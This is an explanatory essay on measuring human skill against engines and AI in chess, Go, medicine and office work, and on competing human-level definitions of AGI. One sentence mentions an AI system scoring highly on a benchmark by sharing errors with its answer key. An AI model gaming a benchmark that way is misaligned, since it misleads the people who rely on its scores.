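Researchers use this method to compare players who never met and to study how experts change when a stronger teacher becomes available. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) explains that they grade decisions as well as results because results are scarce and depend partly on luck and the opponent. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but at 30 graded moves per game, that gives researchers 1,500 decisions to study.

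### Average centipawn loss

Chess engines measure an advantage in pawns, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. The loss on a move is the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the player's move. Suppose a player makes these six moves.

| Move | After the best move | After the move played | Loss in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 13 | +0.35 | +0.25 | 10 |
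| 14 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 15 |
| 15 | +0.10 | −1.10 | 120 |
| 16 | −1.05 | −1.10 | 5 |
| 17 | +6.50 | +4.00 | 250 |

The first five moves lose 150 centipawns, an average of 30. The opponent then blunders, and on move 17 the player loses 250 centipawns in a position that is easily won either way. That move raises the average to 67. Researchers therefore often leave out positions that are already decided. Some also measure the loss as a change in the chance of winning, which is nearly the same at +4.00 as at +6.50.

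### Ranking the world champions

*Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) compared fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik, by their average loss in title matches. The engine Crafty searched more than 37,000 positions to a depth of 12 plies, or six moves by each side. The study skipped the opening moves, because recent champions benefited from a century of opening theory, and ignored moves when both evaluations were more than two pawns from level.

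José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 10.1 centipawns, just ahead of Kramnik with 10.6. Steinitz came last with 23.0.

Capablanca preferred quiet positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. To allow for this, Guid and Bratko measured how much Crafty's choice of move changed as it searched deeper. Each time a new move came out best, they added its lead over the second-best move. If this happened twice, with leads of 0.30 and 0.15, the position's complexity was 0.45. Capablanca's positions had the lowest average complexity, 0.28, and Steinitz's had the highest, 0.41. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came out ahead with 10.5 to Capablanca's 11.1 (lower is better).

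The player with the smaller average loss per move in a game usually got the better result, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Crafty could therefore detect mistakes that lost games, but it could not necessarily distinguish between two champions whose averages differed by half a centipawn per move.

Crafty was also weaker than some of the champions. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) objected that the ranking showed only who played most like Crafty, which would have come first with a loss of zero. His example was a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov that Crafty marked down by more than two pawns.

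Guid and Bratko's reply was that a fallible engine can still put players in the right order. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability c, and each spreads its mistakes evenly over n inferior moves. The engine then agrees with the player's move with probability

p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) ÷ n

If c is 70% and n is 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but the order is right.

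The formula assumes that players and the engine make their mistakes independently. The weakest player would score 100% and rank first if they made exactly the same mistakes as the engine, just as an AI system can score highly on a benchmark by sharing the errors in its answer key.

Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with a stronger engine, Rybka 3, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca and Kramnik still led, and Max Euwe and Steinitz still came last. But Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, who had ranked above him with Crafty, and Bobby Fischer did much better than before. So only large gaps between players seem reliable. Evaluations of a single position can also vary widely between engines. Ten program versions gave one position from a 1914 game evaluations between −0.35 and +0.20.

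### From choices to a rating

Average loss ignores the other moves a player could have made, although a good move is much easier to find when every alternative loses a rook. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used Rybka 3's evaluations of up to 50 possible moves in each position, along with the move the player chose. Their model first gives every move a weight:

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

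Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one, in pawns, after an adjustment that shrinks differences when one side is far ahead. The sensitivity s is smaller for players who notice smaller differences. The exponent c measures how consistently a player avoids bad moves. If the best move has probability p₀, every other move has probability p₀^(1/y), and p₀ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

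The model gives the following probabilities for a hypothetical position with only three moves, using the values Regan and Haworth fitted for a leading grandmaster and for a club player.

| Move | Rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) | Rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | 59% |
| 0.10 worse | 30% | 31% |
| 0.40 worse | 2% | 10% |

The two players choose the slightly inferior move about equally often, but the club player makes the clear mistake five times as often.

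Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players with nearly equal ratings, at every hundred points from 1600 to 2700. An analyst can then fit s and c to a player's moves and look up the corresponding rating.

They used the model to test the common belief that chess ratings had become inflated. For players rated 2500, s was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s. The same rating therefore stood for about the same quality of play for thirty years.

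The method was less precise for neighbouring groups. Players rated 1800 scored slightly better than players rated 1900, and Regan and Haworth had not yet calculated margins of error. They also estimated Rybka's strength at the search depth they used to be 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players they were measuring.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Chess engines overtook people gradually, but in Go the change was sudden. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and players could use similar programs from 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

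KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, chose a move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's.

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the professional's, the decision quality is 97.

Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. In each game, Shin and colleagues also identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. Over the decades, these novel moves had tended to come later as more sequences became known, but after 2016 professionals played them earlier. The next table shows how the quality of novel and other moves changed, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. The baseline is the quality of other moves before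 the new programs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Playing an original move used to reduce a professional's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points, and now reduces it by about 0.1. A player makes 30 of a game's first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who hasn't improved.

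Professionals seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues left those out, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, and by that point nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement. Professionals all gained access to AI at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty itself made decisions better. KataGo also works much like the programs the professionals had been studying. If players adopted preferences that KataGo shares with those programs, their scores would rise even where the preferences were wrong.

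*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another study by Shin's team that provides better causal evidence. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

### What makes a machine a fair standard?

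Grading people against a machine is reasonable if the machine gets better results than they do, everyone agrees on what a good result is, and other strong machines would give similar grades. Chess and Go easily meet the first two conditions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 in games between programs.

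A machine that beats the best human players is still a provisional standard. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, point out that the version of AlphaGo that beat the world's top player 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 to its successor a few months later. The earlier version must have preferred some moves that were mistakes, and a player graded against it would have lost points for avoiding them.

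The engine's best move may also be the wrong choice for a person. Suppose a player in a drawn position can make a safe move that keeps the draw, or a risky one that loses if the opponent finds a difficult reply. The engine evaluates the risky move as if the opponent will find that reply. If this opponent would miss it 70% of the time and then lose, the risky move scores 0.7 points on average and the safe one scores 0.5. Average centipawn loss would still count the risky move as a mistake. Riis makes the related point that every move that keeps a draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, so a player has to choose between them by thinking about the actual opponent.

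Magnus Carlsen went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, a record in elite chess, and often gave up material for long-term pressure. By Bilalić and colleagues' measures, his play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but didn't reach his level of the early 2010s. Perhaps his moves were harder for people to answer than for an engine, though luck and the strength of his opponents could also explain the difference between his results and the measured quality of his play.

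People can score high on agreement with a machine by copying it. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that human Go moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, which suggests that people copy AI solutions. Copying a stronger player is a sensible way to improve, but it makes agreement weaker evidence of understanding. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes more generally that average loss measures a player's distance from the engine, not the player's errors.

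### Elite chess from 1985 to 2021

Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million chess moves against Stockfish 16, a far stronger engine than those used by Guid and Bratko or Regan and Haworth. For each year, they took the games of the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over age 65, and included the opponents' moves.

The top players improved fairly steadily, but young players improved abruptly in about 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet gave them access to strong engines and large collections of games. The study found a correlation of 0.75 between the top players' accuracy and the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines made players better, because accuracy and engine strength both rose over the same decades.

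A new generation of neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. According to the paper's introduction, players improved markedly then too, but the paper's results show no such jump. The quality of play among the top players and juniors fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of the pandemic or a shift towards faster games.

Stockfish 16 uses a neural network itself, so if imitating such engines were enough to raise a player's score, elite scores should have risen when players began training with them. They did not, which is some evidence against the worry about copying.

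Go players may have improved so suddenly because professionals went from having no useful machine to having one that beat them all. By the figures Bilalić and colleagues cite, the best Go program before neural networks had a rating of about 2000, and the best person almost 4000. Chess players could already learn from stronger engines, the best of which were about 200 points ahead of the best people before neural networks.

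### Medicine and office work

In breast screening, researchers have a better standard than a machine because they can wait and see who had cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, judged radiologists and an AI system by the same outcomes. A woman counted as having cancer if a tissue sample confirmed it, and as healthy if she remained free of cancer for 24 months. The first radiologist to read a scan caught 63.7% of the cancers.

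Grading radiologists by how often they agree with an AI system would be hard to defend. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists in experiments. But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in actual screening, the two performed similarly. It also isn't completely settled how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. A system that flags more scans finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women, and how many scans the same software flags depends on the cut-off a hospital chooses.

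Office work usually meets each of the three conditions less clearly than chess does. A company may not find out for years whether a strategy memo was right, and two managers may want different things from it.

Employers may still be tempted to use AI as the standard. *Quick Thoughts on the Benchmark Inversion in AI*, a short essay, predicts that they will ask whether a person can justify replacing an AI, rather than the reverse. It offers no measurements, but a hypothetical example shows how such a standard could mislead. Suppose an AI system codes 100 invoices and gets 5 wrong. A clerk who copies all 100 answers agrees with the system 100% of the time, while one who corrects the 5 mistakes agrees 95% of the time. Grading the clerks by agreement would give the more accurate one the lower score.

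### Measuring people and AI together

Some researchers want to measure how well people and machines work together instead of comparing them. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML conference, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that the usual focus on AI that beats people on its own steers development towards replacing them. They would still test systems alone, but would judge progress mainly by how well human–AI teams perform. As a first experiment, they suggest giving the same real software problems to programmers alone, AI alone, and programmers working with AI. Researchers would record the quality of the work, the time it took and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions.

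Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make a similar case in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* and call such tests centaur evaluations, after the creature that is half human and half horse. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on the project describes the result as a function of two inputs:

Y = f(K, L)

The team's performance, Y, depends on K, the amount of computing the AI may use, and L, the number of minutes a person works. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's. Suppose a person working alone for an hour scores 50, an AI alone scores 70, and the two together score 80. If the team scores 76 when the person works for only ten minutes, those ten minutes add 6 points to the AI's score and the other fifty add 4. An employer could use these figures to decide where a person's time is worth most.

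This is more informative than a win rate against professionals, but it is expensive because testing each new model requires new human participants. According to the Stanford page, the project's own evaluations are still in preparation.

Sweden has already run a much larger test of a human–AI team. In the MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had either ordinary breast screening, with two radiologists reading each scan, or screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped the radiologists with their decisions. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results.

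| Per 1,000 women | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI support, and the support cut their reading work by 44%. Because women were assigned to the two groups at random, the trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI support were better at finding cancer than radiologists without it.

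It is less clear how much the women benefited. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, but the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

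The MASAI trial does not show what the radiologists contributed, because AI alone did not read any group's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested AI both alone and with a radiologist. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist with AI found 104 and AI alone found 98. The radiologist seems to have added about six cancers, though the margins of error overlap.

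### When a person makes the result worse

When an AI system far outperforms people, a human reviewer may add nothing. Suppose a reviewer corrects 90% of the system's mistakes but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. These rates are the same in every row of the table.

| AI alone | Mistakes corrected, per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled, per 100 answers | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
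| 90% | 9.0 | 1.8 | 97.2% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 98.0% |

The reviewer helps the weakest system a great deal and makes the other two worse. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.2%, the reviewer spoils more answers than they correct, since at that rate corrections (0.9 × 2.2) and spoiled answers (0.02 × 97.8) are about equal. A company may still have reason to keep the reviewer below that rate. If an uncorrected mistake does a hundred times as much harm as a spoiled answer, even the 99.9% system is better with a reviewer.

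Sánchez describes evidence of this problem from a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors without AI scored 74%, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 2-point gain could be due to chance, so the doctors got little or nothing from a model that did much better without them. This is one trial with an old model, and written cases omit the examination and conversation that doctors are good at. But a newer model doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the doctors had difficulty using advice that was already better than their own judgement.

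People can also follow an AI's bad advice. Sánchez reports that mammogram readers in one experiment became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that in another study wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. Fortune (2026) similarly warns that office workers who use AI in sophisticated ways aren't immune to its errors. If a reviewer accepts everything the AI produces, the employer pays a salary for the same score the AI would get alone.

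Long use of AI may weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. In one trial of colonoscopy, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. That study was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes could check whether they still can by testing them periodically with the software switched off.

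## How do definitions of AGI based on human-level performance hold up?

Most definitions of AGI take people as the standard, but they differ on which people and which tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

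In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, followed that month with "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

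### Five human standards

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on the share of skilled people a system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In late 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage publicly bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

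| Standard | Which people | Which tasks | How results combine | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | Not specified | Undecided |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | A wide range of mental tasks | Percentile reached on most tasks | No test covers the whole range |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Sum, with at most 10 points each | No official score since GPT-5's 57% |
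| ARC Prize | People in general | Any skill people can learn | Every skill, learned as efficiently | ARC-AGI-3 passed, but no claim of AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage | From ordinary filmgoers to prize winners | Ten listed tasks | At least eight of ten | Open until the end of 2027 |

The same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, those based on psychological tests or on learning did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts need updating because they rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the disagreement between definitions remains.

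### What is most economically valuable work?

The charter does not specify how to add up work. If work is measured by its market value, an AI system that outperforms people at work worth $60 billion a year in a $100 billion economy meets the definition. But once machines do that work cheaply, competition will push its price down. If the price falls by 80%, the same work is worth $12 billion in a $52 billion economy, or 23% of the total. The system then no longer meets the definition, even though it is as capable as before and people have not improved.

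It also matters whether "work" means tasks or whole jobs. A system that did nine tenths of every job better than people, but no job completely, would outperform them at most tasks without being able to replace a single worker. In an older survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the experts' median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are 69 years apart even though the two questions describe nearly the same event, since jobs consist of tasks.

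The test results for Astra don't settle whether it performs at human level. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures, which include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes as closer to real office procedures. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether an experienced clerk would score higher or lower than 41.4%, so the result doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at office work.

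Evidence from real businesses is more direct but still limited. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes how an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so one shop proves little. A fair test would give AI systems and experienced managers similar shops and compare the results after a year or two. Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own work is closer to what the charter requires, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

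### Better than half of which people?

Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A system at the top level, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone. They put the leading language models of 2023 at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, Morris and colleagues considered "Competent AGI" the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI.

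The definition compares a system with skilled adults, which can give a much lower percentile than comparing it with all adults. Suppose 1% of adults can program, and a system programs better than half of them. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent, but at the 99.5th percentile of all adults, because it also beats the 99% who can't program.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would measure ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report a percentile for each. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings.

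Scoring at least as well as the median person on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being as good as a typical person, and most people would not meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, though, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be 1 in 11. So a system could fall below the median on one or two faculties and still have a better profile than the great majority of people. Burnell and colleagues still have a good reason to look at each faculty separately, since one serious weakness can stop a system from doing a job.

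No model has a full profile yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academics on new tests, which they plan to keep secret so that developers can't train models on them.

### How GPT-5 got 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organised. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and they define AGI as a score of 100%.

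| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
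| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Because the score for each ability is capped, a system cannot make up for a weakness with superhuman strength elsewhere. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which is tested only up to calculus, so a successor that proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory would gain no points for it. If the successor also knew every fact in every library, it would gain one point. Arithmetic is one of ten speed tests, so a computer that multiplies a billion times faster than a person gets one point for it, the same as a person who is quick at arithmetic.

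The missing points are mostly for things people find easy. In one memory test, the system has to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation, and in another it has to summarise the end of a story that the user showed it the day before. A system that was perfect at everything else but couldn't store new memories would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would have a form of amnesia and its high total would be misleading, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

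"A Definition of AGI" compares the mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. That comparison suggests using the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0%. The sum shows progress that the lowest score would hide, but it also implies that a system scoring 90% is nearly AGI, even if it lacks an ability that almost every job requires.

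The choice of ten equal parts matters less than one might expect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the standard list of human abilities, which counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If they were combined here and their two scores averaged, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%.

It is less clear how an ordinary person would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably lose a few points for calculus or musical rhythm. If the pass mark is 100%, they wouldn't count as generally intelligent, which suggests the pass mark is too high. Burnell and colleagues object that existing attempts to measure AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with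 human performance.

The 57% is more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published an official score for a newer model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the same two scores. Newer models would probably do better. For example, the three points GPT-5 lost on reasoning were for working out hidden rules, which ARC-AGI-3 also tests. If Astra earned all three and nothing else changed, it would score 60%.

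A new score would also require some judgement, because the definition describes kinds of tasks instead of fixing a set of items as benchmarks usually do, and people grade the systems by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They see an advantage in not fixing the items, since graders can always use the best tests available and a developer can't simply train on the answers.

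A system's score would depend heavily on how graders treat tools. For example, an AI agent that saves notes in a file can easily recall a shopping list the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness, such as rereading a huge transcript because it can't remember. They would accept a separate memory module, but the line between a module and a workaround isn't obvious, and up to ten points depend on where graders draw it.

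### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or building in the right knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differed from familiar ones.

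Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 20 practice rounds and the other after 10,000. They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI adds people as the yardstick, which raises the question of what a system has to use efficiently. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra was more efficient than people in moves but far less efficient in money. The gap in cost would be wider still if people were charged only for the energy their brains use, which ARC Prize estimates at less than a tenth of a cent per game. (The energy figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's price, which also has to pay for the hardware.)

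Neither comparison includes preparation. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet. On that view, Astra learned a new game quickly only after an enormous amount of training. A defender of Astra could reply that people also start with a brain shaped by evolution and years of childhood. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge in principle, but there is no agreed way to compare evolution with a training set. ARC Prize avoids the problem by using games that need only very basic knowledge and counting only what happens during the game.

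The words "any skill" create another difficulty, because no finite number of successes can show that a system is AGI, though failure to learn a single skill that people learn easily shows that it isn't. ARC Prize therefore describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A system that passes one of them has closed a known gap but may have others. It could still have many after passing ARC-AGI-3, because the games in that test have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

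### From a high score to general intelligence

People who take a high score as a sign of AGI are relying on an argument with three premises:

- The test measures a particular ability, such as reasoning.
- In people, that ability goes with general intelligence.
- It does so in machines too.

A system can answer a test correctly without using the ability the test is meant to measure. A person who reads a novel on Monday and summarises it on Tuesday must have remembered it. A model may have access to the full text the whole time, so the same summary is evidence that it reads well, but not that it has long-term memory.

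A century of research supports the claim about people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores and strongly predicts performance at work and in education. But these abilities don't always go together. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to use language and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music.

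Krakauer looked for the same pattern in machines. Nineteen language models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than in people. If all the tests in a set have the same correlation r with each other, the share is

share of the common factor = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × r) ÷ number of tests

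With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, this gives (1 + 3 × 0.9) ÷ 4, or about 92%.

Most of the correlation may simply reflect progress over time, although at first sight these results support the claim about machines even more strongly than the claim about people. Among children aged 6 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so their programming and science scores would rise together even if the two abilities were unrelated. Krakauer recognises this problem and also compared models released at about the same time. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards.

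He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, though he admits that four models can't confirm it. The decline is weak evidence of specialisation because saturation could also cause it. The small differences that remain on a saturated test are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything.

GPT-5's profile is stronger evidence against the claim about machines. It scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories. A teacher can safely assume that a student who is excellent at calculus remembers last week's lesson, but nobody could assume that about GPT-5. Krakauer's five benchmarks couldn't have revealed this, because none of them tests whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next.

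Testing many abilities separately, as Hendrycks and Burnell propose, makes the argument depend less on the claim that abilities go together in machines. But their lists come from research on people, and much of it is research on how people differ. An ability that almost everyone has, such as noticing that they have already tried the same thing ten times, may never appear as a separate factor because it varies so little between people. A machine could therefore score 100% and still lack an ability that psychologists had not thought to test.

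### Who moved the goalposts?

Some commentators think AGI has arrived and that sceptics keep changing the definition to avoid admitting it. Musser writes that researchers did something similar when programs beat people at chess and Go, redrawing the line between human and machine intelligence to keep the two apart. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses others of pushing the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025 and considers them met.

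One of the people it criticizes is Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks paper but answered Huang by citing the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Forrester presents this as a shift to a harder test, but the bet is about ten months older than the paper, so Marcus didn't invent a new standard after Astra came out. Forrester's complaint about the tasks themselves is more convincing. Three require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system that failed all three could complete at most seven of the ten, but the bet requires more, so passing means doing at least one thing that almost no human can do.

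ARC Prize has a good defence against the same accusation. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its definition has also stayed the same while its tests have changed, as one would expect if each test is designed to find a remaining gap. But its next tests could weaken this defence. Besides the invention tasks planned for ARC-AGI-4, the foundation is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better. If ordinary people can't do a test's tasks, a system's failure on them doesn't show that it is worse than people at learning.

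The opposite view is that AGI came years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and people can then ask it to do almost anything.

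Like Agüera y Arcas, Morris and colleagues separate breadth from level of performance, and they called the same generation of models "Emerging AGI". The disagreement is mainly about whether a system that attempts almost everything, often badly, should be called simply "AGI". The weakness of Agüera y Arcas' position is that a system can attempt any request and still fail at many of them. GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, scored zero on four of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks test.

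Ben Goertzel, whose book helped popularize the term AGI early on, doesn't think current systems qualify. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection if the standard is human-level performance, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would easily meet it. The lack of creativity is a better objection, because many people are creative. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and expects machines to pass it.

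Bach wants a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less, and learns and reasons much better. That may be a good description of an intelligent machine, but such a system would be well above human level, so his description is an example of what Forrester complains about.

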